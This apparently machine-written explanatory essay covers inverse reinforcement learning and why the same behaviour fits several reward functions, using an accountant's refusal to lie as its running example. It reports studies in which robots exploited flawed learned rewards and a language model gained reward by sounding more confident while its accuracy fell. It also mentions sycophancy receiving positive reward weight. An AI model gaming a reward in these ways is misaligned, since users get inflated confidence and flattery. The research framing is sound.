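# Inferring why someone refuses to lie: how different reward features fit the same choices and predict different ones

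## Why one refusal to lie has many explanations

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring the aims of a person, animal or machine from its choices. The result is a numerical description of those aims, which others can use to predict the agent's behaviour or to build a machine that behaves the same way. The main difficulty is that one set of choices usually fits several aims. For example, a person may refuse to lie because she values honesty, wants a good reputation or fears punishment.

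An accountant has to report her company's sales for the quarter. Her manager offers her a bonus if she overstates them. She knows that if she did, her colleagues would find out and a fine would follow. She turns the bonus down and reports the true figure.

If her reason is honesty, she minds making a false statement, no matter who hears of it or what comes of it. If it is reputation, she minds what her colleagues would think of her. If it is fear of punishment, she minds the fine. In each case she would like the bonus, but something outweighs it. She may have all three reasons in some proportion, but they are easier to think about separately.

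Now suppose the regulator abolishes the fine, the accountant knows this, and nothing else changes. If she refused out of honesty, she will refuse again, because the report would still be false. If she refused to protect her reputation, she will also refuse again, because her colleagues would still find out. If she refused only because she feared the fine, she will misreport, because she no longer has a reason to give up the bonus.

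If the fine is back in place but the true figure would cost a colleague his job, the accountant who fears the fine still tells the truth. So does the honest one, if she weighs only honesty and the bonus. The one who cares about her reputation tells the truth if her colleagues would despise her for falsifying a report, but lies if they would be grateful to her for saving a friend. The truth hurt nobody in the original story, so we can't tell from her refusal of the bonus how much the accountant minds hurting people. If she is kind as well as honest, she might lie to save the job.

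### Rewards, features and weights

A *reward function* is a rule that gives each situation and action a number, on the assumption that the agent is trying to make the number large. "Reward" is a technical word here, and a clear conscience can count towards it as well as money. A *reward feature* is a property of an action or its result that may add to the reward or subtract from it, such as being a false statement or bringing a fine. The *weight* of a feature is how much it counts. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward function as a weighted sum:

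R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, each φ is a feature and each w is its weight. Researchers also use more flexible forms, including neural networks, but the sum is the easiest to read.

In the accountant's case, misreporting has four features: it earns a bonus, it is false, colleagues find out about it, and it brings a fine. The bonus has a positive weight, and each of the other three has a negative or zero weight. A *candidate reason* is an assignment of weights proposed to explain her choices. Honesty, as a candidate reason, puts a large negative weight on falsehood and zero weight on colleagues finding out and on the fine. Of the other two candidates, one puts the large negative weight on colleagues finding out and the other puts it on the fine.

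The *dynamics* are the rules by which actions lead to later situations. In her office, a false report leads to discovery, and discovery leads to a fine. When the regulator abolishes the fine, the dynamics change but her weights stay the same. Lying no longer loses her money, though she dislikes losing it as much as before. This stability is the main reason to learn someone's reward function. Arora and Doshi credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the point that a reward function carries over to new surroundings better than a *policy*, which is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. A small change in the dynamics can make a copied policy useless, but the agent's new behaviour still follows from the same reward function.

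Inverse reinforcement learning takes behaviour, usually along with knowledge of the dynamics, and searches for a reward function that explains it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. The *observed case* is the kind of situation in which the choices took place. A *changed case* differs from it in at least one feature, as when the fine disappears. *Extrapolation* means using the fitted reward function to predict choices in a changed case.

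### A formula for imperfect choices

People do not always take the option they prefer. The *noisy choice model* allows for this by assuming that an agent chooses better options more often, though not always. With two options, telling the truth and lying, the usual formula is

probability of telling the truth = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

where d is the reward of telling the truth minus the reward of lying, and exp(−d) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −d. When d is 0 the two options are equally good and she tells the truth half the time. When d is 1 she tells it about 73% of the time, and when d is 3 about 95%. If lying is the better option by 3, she still tells the truth about 5% of the time.

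This is the two-option case of a rule that economists and computer scientists both use. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the general version, in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(Q/σ). Q is the option's reward, including the later rewards the agent expects to follow from it, and σ sets the amount of noise. When σ is close to zero, the agent almost always picks the best option, and when σ is very large, it picks each option about equally often. The formula above sets σ to 1, which doesn't limit the choices it can describe, because doubling σ has the same effect on her choices as halving every weight.

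The two disciplines interpret the noise differently. In the economists' models, the person always does what is best for her, but she sees things the observer does not, such as a bill that came this morning, so her choices look random from outside. In much of inverse reinforcement learning, randomness is part of the agent's aim, as though it preferred to vary its behaviour. Rawat and Rust say it is unclear, from an economist's standpoint, why anyone should care about that. The economists' reading seems more natural for the accountant, although both readings give the same formula.

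The formula is also a strong assumption about psychology. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that any inference from behaviour to reward needs a model of how the two are related, and that the true relation between human preferences and behaviour is very complex. If the accountant refuses bonuses out of habit, without weighing anything, a reward function fitted to her refusals does not describe how she made them.

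### Why more refusals do not settle the matter

If d is 3, the accountant lies about once in 21 choices, and an observer who saw only that choice would badly misjudge her. Over several hundred choices, this noise averages out.

Too little data is a separate problem with the same solution. An observer who has seen five refusals and no lies cannot tell with any confidence whether d is 1 or 3. The probability of five straight refusals is about 21% if d is 1 and about 78% if d is 3, which favours the larger value by less than four to one. After fifty straight refusals, the odds are more than 500,000 to one.

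*Underdetermination* means that the evidence fits several explanations equally well, and more evidence of the same kind doesn't resolve it. In the accountant's office, every lie is false, gets noticed by her colleagues and brings a fine. These three features always occur together, so d depends only on the sum of their weights. Suppose the honesty candidate and the fear candidate both give a d of 3. Under either candidate, the probability of five refusals is 78% and the probability of fifty is about 9%. The odds between the two candidates were even before the first refusal and are still even after the fiftieth. Researchers call a reward function *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it, under the stated assumptions. The accountant's reward function is not identifiable from refusals of this kind.

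More observations would remove only part of the ambiguity about which reward explains an agent's behaviour. Arora and Doshi attribute the ambiguity largely to the input, which is usually a small and finite set of observations, and this is part of the problem in practice. But Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider an observer who knows the agent's policy exactly, as if from an infinite record, and also knows which model connects the policy to the reward. A whole set of reward functions still fits. They write that these rewards "generalize differently", meaning that they lead to different best behaviour once the surroundings change.

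### Who needs the reason

If the accountant stays in the same job under the same rules, her past refusals are a good guide to her future ones, and her employer doesn't need to know why she refuses. Similarly, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes how a machine can learn a task from an expert and perform it nearly as well, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function.

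Her reason matters to anyone who has to predict what she will do in a new situation. For example, a regulator thinking of abolishing the fine can learn little from her record if there has always been a fine. Rawat and Rust describe a real case of this problem. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour gave economists almost no direct evidence of what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car buyers' preferences under the high tax and used them to predict what buyers would do under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher tax on petrol, would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Such a forecast is reliable only if the estimated preferences are right. If two sets of preferences had fitted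 the Danish data equally well but implied different responses to a tax cut, the data could not have shown which forecast was right.

Anyone who gives a machine a reward learned from the accountant's choices also needs to know why she made them. Learning rewards from people's behaviour is fairly common. Engineers have taught helicopters aerobatic manoeuvres from a human pilot's recorded flights, using a reward with 24 features, and Rawat and Rust report that Google's researchers learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. Suppose a firm trains bookkeeping software on the accountant's refusals. The software pays no fines and has no colleagues to think less of it. It will keep reporting true figures if training put the reward's weight on falsehood, but if the weight is on the fine, it will misreport as soon as a manager asks it to. Testing it on the accountant's own cases would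 not have revealed the problem. Copying her choices directly, without inferring a reward, does not solve this either. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts direct imitation, which replicates the observed behaviour, with a reward, which can in principle carry over to dynamics that nobody has observed.

### Gyges, the shopkeeper and the reward that is always zero

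Philosophers knew the problem long before anyone wrote it as a formula. In the second book of Plato's *Republic*, translated by Paul Shorey in *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1930), Glaucon tells Socrates about a Lydian shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges, who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the kingdom. Glaucon claims that a just man with such a ring would behave exactly like an unjust one, and that this is a strong sign that nobody is just willingly.

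The ring removes the risk of both discovery and punishment. An accountant who wore it and still refused to lie would give good evidence of honesty. If she lied, we still wouldn't know whether concern for her reputation or fear of a fine had stopped her before. Glaucon also proposes a harsher test. A man who seems just receives honours and presents, so an observer cannot tell whether he cares about justice or only about these rewards. Glaucon would therefore give the just man a lifelong reputation for injustice, have him whipped and racked, and see whether he stays just. Under this test, reputation and fear of punishment give him reasons to abandon justice, whereas the ring only removes them as reasons to be just. Plato offers this as a thought experiment, and Glaucon only asserts how people would behave with the ring, but economists have since put volunteers in rooms where nobody can trace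 a lie to them.

Immanuel Kant's example in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) is closer to the accountant's. A shopkeeper charges everyone the same fair price, so that even a child can buy from him safely. Kant thought this was far from enough to show that the man acts from duty, because a shopkeeper with many customers profits from a reputation for fair dealing. Another year of fair prices in the same busy shop would not help us tell whether he acts from duty or for profit.

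Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the difficulty into machine learning with *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They called it degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed behaviour optimal, even when the observer knows the entire policy. The extreme example is a reward function that is zero everywhere. If nothing the accountant does changes her reward, refusing the bonus and accepting it are both optimal. Jordan Alexander calls solutions of this sort "just silly" in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018).

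Under the noisy choice model, the zero reward function fits the accountant's choices badly. If every reward is zero, d is 0 and she should lie half the time, so ten refusals in a row would have a probability of about one in a thousand. Ng and Russell needed a different remedy because they assumed that the agent always acts optimally. They looked for the reward function that puts the largest gap between the observed behaviour and the next best alternative, with a preference for functions whose rewards are small and mostly zero. Applied to the accountant, this also rules out the zero function, and it may well favour a single reason over a mixture of three. But it can't be used to choose among honesty, reputation and fear of the fine, because each needs only one weight besides the bonus and each can make the gap between truth and lying equally wide.

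## Fitting the candidate reasons and predicting changed cases

To compare the accountant's possible reasons, an observer can write each one as a set of weights and calculate how often it leads her to tell the truth. The example needs five features:

- h is 1 if lying means making a false statement. It would be 0 if she could mislead people just by keeping quiet.
- r is 1 if other people would think worse of her for lying, 0 if they would never find out, and −1 if they would think better of her.
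- p is 1 if a penalty follows the lie, and 0 if not.
- c is 1 if the truth would harm someone, and 0 if not.
- g is what she gains by lying.

As before, d is the reward of telling the truth minus the reward of lying, and the probability that she tells the truth is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). In terms of the five features,

d = wh·h + wr·r + wp·p − wc·c − g

The weights wh, wr and wp measure how much she minds making a false statement, losing people's good opinion and paying a penalty. They are positive here because each makes lying worse, which favors telling the truth. The weight wc measures how much she minds harming someone, and it has a minus sign because in this story the truth does the harm. All the weights are in units of the bonus, which is worth 1 to her. If wh is 4, she minds making one false statement as much as she values four bonuses.

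She makes one choice and its results follow at once, so the example leaves out potential shaping, a change to a reward function that moves reward between earlier and later moments without affecting which behaviour is best.

### Beliefs and missing features

The values of r and p depend on what she believes, because a fine can deter her only if she expects it. If the regulator abolished the fine yesterday and she hasn't heard, p is still 1. An observer who assumes she has heard will wrongly take her next refusal as evidence that fines don't matter to her.

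She may also be unsure whether a lie will lead to a fine. If she thinks the chance is even, p is 0.5. Someone with a wp of 4 and no other reason to be truthful then tells the truth 73% of the time, compared with 95% if she is sure of the fine. An observer who doesn't know what she expects also can't distinguish a wp of 8 and an even chance of a fine from a wp of 4 and a certain fine, because both produce the same choices.

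A different problem arises when the list is missing a feature. If the accountant copies the true figure from the ledger purely out of habit, and habit isn't on the list, the formula will still fit her refusals well, but it will wrongly attribute them to some mixture of honesty, concern for her reputation and fear.

If a habit feature is 1 whenever the accountant follows her usual routine and has a weight of 4, the formula makes the same predictions as it does for an honest person as long as the routine stays the same. Abolishing the fine or making lies impossible to trace doesn't change the routine, so neither change distinguishes habit from honesty. The predictions differ if, for example, the company brings in a new reporting form with no figure to copy. The honest accountant still tells the truth 95% of the time, while one who acts only from habit does so 27% of the time.

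### One record, four candidate reasons

In the observed case h, r and p are all 1, c is 0 and g is 1. The formula becomes

d = wh + wr + wp − 1

Any three weights that add up to 4 make d equal to 3, so that she tells the truth 95% of the time. These four candidate reasons all do so, with the weights in the order wh, wr, wp:

- A, honesty: (4, 0, 0)
- B, reputation: (0, 4, 0)
- C, punishment: (0, 0, 4)
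- D, a mixture: (2, 1, 1)

Bayes' rule updates the probability of each candidate according to how likely her choice was under that candidate. In the observed case, each choice has the same probability under all four candidates, so an observer who starts with 25% for each candidate still has 25% for each after any number of refusals or lies.

Unequal starting opinions don't change either. Suppose a cynic gives fear of punishment 70% and each of the other candidates 10%, while a more trusting observer gives honesty 70% and each of the others 10%. After a thousand refusals, each still has the opinion they started with. They agree about what the accountant will do next quarter. But only because their starting opinions differ, the cynic predicts that she would tell the truth 47% of the time without a fine, and the trusting observer predicts 88%.

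Changing the size of the bonus gives the observer new information, but it doesn't help distinguish A, B, C and D. The observer has been assuming that the bonus is worth 1 to her, but d would also be 3 if the bonus were worth 3 and the weights added up to 6. Doubling the bonus would show which is right, because she would then tell the truth 88% of the time if the original bonus was worth 1 and 50% if it was worth 3. With enough different bonuses, an observer could work out both the sum of the weights and the value of money to her. But A, B, C and D have the same sum, so they make the same prediction for every bonus. Even a large and varied set of observations can fail to distinguish them if the three features never vary separately.

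### The four candidates in changed cases

The table shows how often each candidate leads the accountant to tell the truth in the observed case and in three changed cases.

| Candidate | Observed case | Penalty removed | Lie undiscoverable | Harmful truth, wc = 2 | Harmful truth, wc = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honesty | 95% | 95% | 95% | 88% | 12% |
| B, reputation | 95% | 95% | 27% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
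| C, punishment | 95% | 27% | 27% | 12% | 0.2% |
| D, mixture | 95% | 88% | 73% | 27% | 0.7% |

When the penalty disappears, p falls to 0. Under C, d is then −1, which reflects only the bonus, while the predictions of A and B don't change. D loses one unit out of four and its prediction drops only to 88%, so a few more choices without the penalty would not be enough to distinguish D from A with much confidence.

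If nobody can trace the lie, r and p are both 0. Now B behaves like C, and only A still gives 95%.

The harmful truth differs from the observed case in several ways. A colleague would lose his job if the accountant reported the true figure, so c is 1. The rest of the office would approve of a lie to save him, so r is −1. There is no fine and no bonus. Under candidate B, with a wc of 2, d is −4 − 2 = −6, because her colleagues' approval and the harm to one of them both favour the lie. She tells the truth about once in 400 choices, compared with 95% of the time in the observed case. Under A, d is 4 − 2 = 2, and she still tells the truth 88% of the time.

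With a wc of 6, A's prediction falls to 12%. In both versions of A, she refuses the bonus because she minds making false statements, and she minds it equally. The versions differ only in how much she minds the harm. Her refusals give no evidence about that, because c was 0 every time, so wc had no effect.

The record does at least fix the sum of the other three weights at 4. If none of them can be negative, the chance that she tells the truth without a fine must lie between 27% and 95%. Without this restriction, it could lie anywhere between 0% and 100%. For example, a person who enjoys deceiving people but is very afraid of fines might have the weights (−2, 0, 6), which also add up to 4. She would tell the truth 5% of the time once the fine was gone.

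The signs of weights can be restricted during fitting. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward for language models made up of weighted rubric items. The weights were fitted to the preferences of the model Gemma, which judged responses by the written principles for Anthropic's model Claude. These principles discourage sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, yet its fitted weight came out positive. The researchers therefore also fitted a version in which undesirable behaviours could not receive positive weights. They had a document that listed which behaviours were undesirable. In the accountant's case, requiring that wh not be negative is an assumption about her, and it would be false for a few people.

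### What a fitting program chooses when the data do not decide

Most fitting programs return a single set of weights. If many sets fit equally well, something other than the data determines which one the program returns, often a setting the user never thought about.

A common setting penalises the sum of the squared weights to keep them from growing needlessly large. This sum is 16 for candidate A and 6 for D. For three weights that add up to 4, the smallest possible sum is about 5.3, so the program sets each weight to 1.33. With enough data, the penalty hardly affects the weights' total, but it still determines how that total is divided. The program therefore reports that the accountant cares equally about honesty, her reputation and the fine. It also sets wc to 0, because a larger value would add to the penalty without improving the fit. It predicts that she will tell the truth 84% of the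 time without a fine, 58% of the time if the lie is undiscoverable and 50% of the time if the truth is harmful.

These numbers come from the penalty on squared weights and are not findings about the accountant. They also depend on the units. Suppose the fine is 2,000 dollars and someone enters it in thousands, so that p is 2 instead of 1. Each unit of wp now adds twice as much to her resistance to the bonus, and the solution with the smallest penalty becomes (0.67, 0.67, 1.33). The fine now accounts for two thirds of that resistance, and the predicted rate of truth-telling without a fine falls from 84% to 58%, although she and her choices are the same.

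A program without a penalty can behave the same way. Many programs start with every weight at zero and improve the fit in small steps. Because h, r and p have the same value in every observation, each step changes their weights by the same amount, so the weights stay equal. If the three weights start out unequal, the differences between them stay the same.

Another option, close to Ng and Russell's, is to prefer explanations with few nonzero weights, which rules out D but not A, B or C. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) point out in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* that counting nonzero weights leads to hard optimisation problems. Programs often penalise the sum of the weights' absolute values instead. That sum is 4 for all four candidates, so this penalty doesn't rule out any of them, including D.

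Shehab and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with an agent that walks from one place to another, perhaps because it likes the second place and perhaps because it dislikes the first. They describe several other rules for picking one reward function out of many, and say there is generally no consensus about which to use. The rules include the widest gap, which Ng and Russell used, and maximum entropy, which chooses the reward under which the observed behaviour is most probable. Neither rule separates A, B, C and D, because all four give the same gap between truth and lying and the same probability for every record.

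Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning often uses a reward that depends only on the agent's situation, and not on the action that led there, so that the reward carries over to new surroundings. This restriction would be odd for the accountant because being fined and being despised are situations, whereas making a false statement is an action. It would exclude honesty from the start unless the description of her situation included the fact that she had lied.

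Shehab and colleagues study rewards that can change over time, and one of their methods finds the reward that explains the behaviour with the fewest changes. If the accountant reports true figures for five years and starts to misreport in the month after the fine disappears, fear of the fine explains all of her behaviour with constant weights. Honesty explains it only if she stopped minding falsehood in that same month. The preference for few changes is reasonable here, but the case separates the two explanations mainly because p finally changed while h stayed the same.

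### Held-out accuracy and the spoon behind the head

The usual check on a fitted model is to see how well it predicts data held back from the fitting. If an observer fits the weights to half of the accountant's record and tests them on the other half, all four candidates always predict that the accountant tells the truth, and they are right about 95% of the time. Because the held-out choices come from the same observed case, the test can show that the sum is correct but not how it divides.

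*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is an early demonstration that this happens in practice. The researchers used simulated robots. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a patient's arm. Each task has a known true reward, so the researchers could compare it with the reward their program learned.

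They trained a robot on the true reward, then made it act at random for varying shares of the time, from none to all, to get a mixture of good and bad attempts. They formed all 52,326 possible pairs from 324 attempts and used the true reward to label the better attempt in each pair. A neural network then learned a reward from these comparisons, using the same logistic formula as for the accountant, with d as the difference between the two attempts' rewards. Finally, they trained a new robot to maximize this learned reward.

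| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward caused these failures, not the training of the new robots. In each task, the learned reward gave the failing robot a higher score than a robot that did the task properly. In Reacher, the failing robot scored 45.0 and the successful one scored 3.4.

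In the feeding task, the true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the learned reward often depended on the signed difference in their positions. Suppose the mouth is at 0, with negative positions in front of the face and positive positions behind it. A spoon 10 centimetres in front of the mouth is at −10, and one 5 centimetres in front is at −5. The rules "a smaller distance is better" and "a larger number is better" both rank the second spoon higher. They give the same ranking for every pair of spoons in front of the face, and nearly all the attempts in the data approached the mouth from there. The rankings can differ when a spoon is behind the face. A spoon at +10 is worse than one in the mouth under the first rule, but better under the second. The robot learned to move the spoon towards the head and then on behind it.

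The failure in Reacher came from a weak correlation in the training data. Attempts in which the arm moved fast were slightly better on average, so the learned reward gave a small positive weight to speed. This hardly mattered at ordinary speeds, but the new robot folded its arm and spun so fast that the speed term outweighed everything else. A search for high reward tends to find cases where the learned reward fails, even if nobody has thought of them. This makes a wrong reward more dangerous in a machine that optimises it than in a forecast of what an accountant will do.

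More data of the same kind helped in some tasks much more than in others. As the number of comparisons grew from 780 to 52,326, success in Feeding rose from 6% to 60%, but in Itch Scratching it rose only from 0% to 1%. A simulated running robot called Half Cheetah was a partial exception. Given at least 7,140 comparisons, its learned reward rated the good runner about as highly as the runner trained on that reward, or higher. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the true reward being simple, since it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was directly available to the network as an input. The features in these tasks were also less strictly tied together than the accountant's. They usually occurred together but occasionally separated, so the data contained some evidence about which ones mattered, although the fitting often made poor use of it.

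The researchers also removed the features that the true reward doesn't use. This greatly improved results on Reacher but didn't help on Feeding, where the problem came from the spoon's position, which the true reward does use. A formula with the right features can therefore still give wrong predictions if it uses them in the wrong way. The accountant's formula could have this fault too. It assumes that a fine twice as large deters her twice as much, but she may dread any fine equally.

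Another of their experiments resembles the case of the accountant's habit. They hid the information about the food from the network that learned the feeding reward, although the preferences still depended on that information. A robot trained on the learned reward succeeded in 97% of trials when the network had the information and in 4% when it did not. Without it, the network gave weight to a joint angle and to parts of the robot's movements that had no bearing on the true reward, and it gave too much weight to the distance to the mouth. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of trials without seeing the food, so the information was needed only to infer the reward.

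### Spurious features in rewards for language models

Developers of language models also often learn a reward from comparisons. People choose the better of two responses to a request, and the developers fit a *reward model*, a network trained to give the chosen response a higher score. Researchers call a feature *spurious* if it correlates with what people want in the training data but isn't itself what they want. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* gives long-windedness, an agreeable tone and sycophancy as examples.

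*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with the same structure as the accountant's. Someone wants a robot to pick up a box big enough for toys, and always chooses a large red box over a small blue one. A reward model can fit these choices perfectly using only colour, and it may then score a small red box above a large blue one. The researchers therefore ask the person for a short reason, such as "because it picks up the large box", and make the part of the reward that matches the reason account for the preference. They report up to 1.5 times the accuracy of other methods when the correlations change. The method relies on people giving their real reasons. Someone choosing a toy box has no motive to hide them, but an accountant who cares only about her reputation would probably say that she values honesty.

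In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue that more data often fails to separate correlated features, even when the correlation is imperfect, as it usually is in real data. They analyse direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. At the start, each training step raises the weight on a feature in proportion to how much more of it the preferred responses have on average. If the preferred responses tend to be longer, length gains weight at once. A feature can also gain weight just because it is correlated with one that people care about. The researchers prove that in general some of this spurious weight remains even with unlimited data. More data reduces the errors that come from having too few examples, but not those that come from a change in the correlations.

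Ordinary logistic fitting finds the right weights, given unlimited data, if people's choices follow the noisy choice model exactly, the list of features is complete and the features sometimes vary separately. Moya and colleagues do not assume that people follow this model. Their proof also replaces the logistic curve with a straight line, which is accurate only while the differences in score are small. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the problem is unavoidable, and the evidence that it is common comes more from their experiments.

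In one of these, the researchers trained a neural network on artificial comparisons and then reversed the correlation between the spurious features and quality. The network then picked the better option only about 25% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it was mostly following the spurious features. According to a LessWrong post on the same work, *Tie Training Can Make DPO RLHF Trained AIs Generalize Better*, this figure stayed the same as the number of comparisons grew from 2,000 to 128,000.

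In another experiment, a small language model recommended hotels. Only price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, but during training the building's age, lobby size and number of employees were almost perfectly correlated with quality. The model chose correctly 92% of the time while the correlation held, 74% when the researchers removed it and 64% when they reversed it.

Their remedy is to add *ties*, pairs of options that are equally good but differ in spurious features, and to randomly label one option in each pair the winner. In the hotel experiment, this left the first figure at 92% and raised the others to 83% and 87%. A tie for the accountant might be a choice between two true reports, one of which would impress her colleagues more. If she chose each half the time, d would be 0, so the weight on her colleagues' opinion would also have to be 0.

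But a developer who trains a model on ties has already decided what the model should ignore and uses random labels to teach it to do so, whereas someone observing the accountant is still trying to find out what she ignores. He can't assume that she considers the two reports equally good, because that would assume the answer. He has to offer her the choice and see what she does.

Even the developer needs someone to judge that two responses are equally good, and a commenter on the LessWrong post asked what happens if appearances fool the judge. The reply was that ties cannot take a model beyond the most careful judgement available, but can reduce its reliance on features that would mislead a less careful judge. The post also claims that ties work on features nobody has thought of, as long as some of the pairs differ in them, which would be an advantage over methods that need a list of features.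 *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) selects ties for a limited training budget by their influence on the model's reliance on spurious features.

Other researchers try to take the spurious feature out of the reward. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes the aim in causal terms, as a reward that stays the same when only something irrelevant changes, such as the length or style of a response. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) proposes training the network so that its internal description of a response no longer reveals the spurious feature but keeps everything that matters. This can work if the spurious feature and the relevant one sometimes occur separately. In the accountant's office they never do, so a description that hides whether a lie brings a fine must also hide whether the report is false.

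Removing a feature can also shift the problem to another one. If an observer who refuses to believe that the accountant fears fines deletes p and fits the formula again, honesty and reputation will take over p's share of the 4, and the fit will be exactly as good. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift in the behaviour of a language model trained with a reward model, minus a penalty for long responses. As the researchers raised the penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The model's average stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The researchers attribute the shift to reward models favouring confident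 answers as well as long ones, so that when longer responses no longer earned more reward, the model gained reward by sounding sure.

Developers usually check such corrections by scoring the corrected reward on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a correction that works, one that moves the bias to another feature and one that goes too far can all get exactly the same scores on this check, even if the checker knows the true reward of every response in the set. The difference shows up only in the responses that a model produces after training on the corrected reward. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out a shift to another feature.

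This limits what gains reported elsewhere can show. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), for example, describes training on ties and on pairs of responses that differ in one relevant quality at a time. It reports an improvement of up to 5.4% in average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark. The training pairs are well suited to separating features that usually occur together. But RewardBench is a fixed set of responses of the kind the theorem covers, so a higher score on it does not by itself show that the reward has stopped relying on spurious features.

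Lamparth and colleagues recommend training a model on the corrected reward and measuring how several other features change, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They acknowledge that this can detect a shift only to a feature that someone is measuring. Their theory also assumes that no feature exactly duplicates another, so it doesn't cover the accountant's record, where falsehood, discovery and the fine have matching values in every case.

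## What behaviour can reveal about a reward in general

In the accountant's example so far, every result of a choice arrived at once. Usually an action also leads to later situations that matter to the person. This gives an observer one more way to explain the same behaviour, because the person may value what the act leads to rather than the act itself. For an agent who follows the noisy choice model, a theorem describes exactly how much this ambiguity leaves open about the reward.

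To cover choices over time, the model needs a *discount factor*, written γ. This is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step the agent has to wait for it. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes one step later counts as 9 now. As before, an agent in situation s chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and V(s′) is the value of that situation, given all that may follow from it. E is the average over the situations the action may lead to. The value V(s) of any situation is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over the actions available there, which is a little higher than the Q of the best action.

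### The theorem and why it holds

Suppose the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor, the amount of noise and the exact probability of every action in every situation. Two reward functions r and r′ then produce the same behaviour if and only if some function Φ, which gives each situation a number, satisfies

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

for every situation and action. This change from r to r′ is *potential shaping*, and Φ is the *potential*. The behaviour therefore fixes the reward function up to potential shaping and no further. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with the first proof, in 2002. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved it in the terms of machine learning.

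Shaping does not change behaviour. An action that leads to s′ gains γΦ(s′) now, but the agent loses Φ(s′) one step later, and after discounting the two cancel. Only −Φ(s) remains, so Q(s, a) falls by Φ(s) for every action in situation s. The action probabilities depend only on the differences in Q between actions, so they stay the same.

The other half of the proof shows that nothing except shaping has this effect. In the noisy choice model, the logarithm of an action's probability π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s). Putting in the formula for Q and rearranging gives

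r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The observer can calculate the first term from the behaviour, but the behaviour gives no direct information about V. Cao and colleagues show that for any choice of V, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed choices. If two reward functions produce the same choices, subtracting one from the other cancels the logarithm and leaves a difference in the form of potential shaping, with Φ equal to the first function's V minus the second's.

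Counting leads to the same answer. With 10 situations and 3 actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find. The probabilities of the three actions in a situation must add up to 1, so each situation gives only two independent numbers, or 20 in all. Ten unknowns remain, one for each situation.

More data cannot show which of the reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour equally well is the agent's own. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks one of these functions by a least-squares rule and studies how accurately a limited record of behaviour can recover it. A longer record brings the estimate closer to that function, which need not be the agent's own.

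The noise in the accountant's choices helps the observer estimate d. Because she sometimes takes the worse option, the frequency of her lies shows how far d is above zero. If she always took the better option, her refusals would show only that d is above zero.

### Valuing the truth or the trust it brings

Suppose two accountants, Anna and Beth, can each get a bonus worth 1 by lying. Anna gets a reward of 4 from telling the truth. Beth gets nothing from telling the truth, but a reward of 4/γ from being trusted afterwards. In their office, telling the truth always leads to trust and lying always leads to distrust, and neither accountant has any decisions to make after that.

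With γ at 0.9, Beth's reward for being trusted is about 4.44. She receives it one step later, so it is worth 4 when she chooses. For both women d is 4 − 1 = 3, and both tell the truth 95% of the time.

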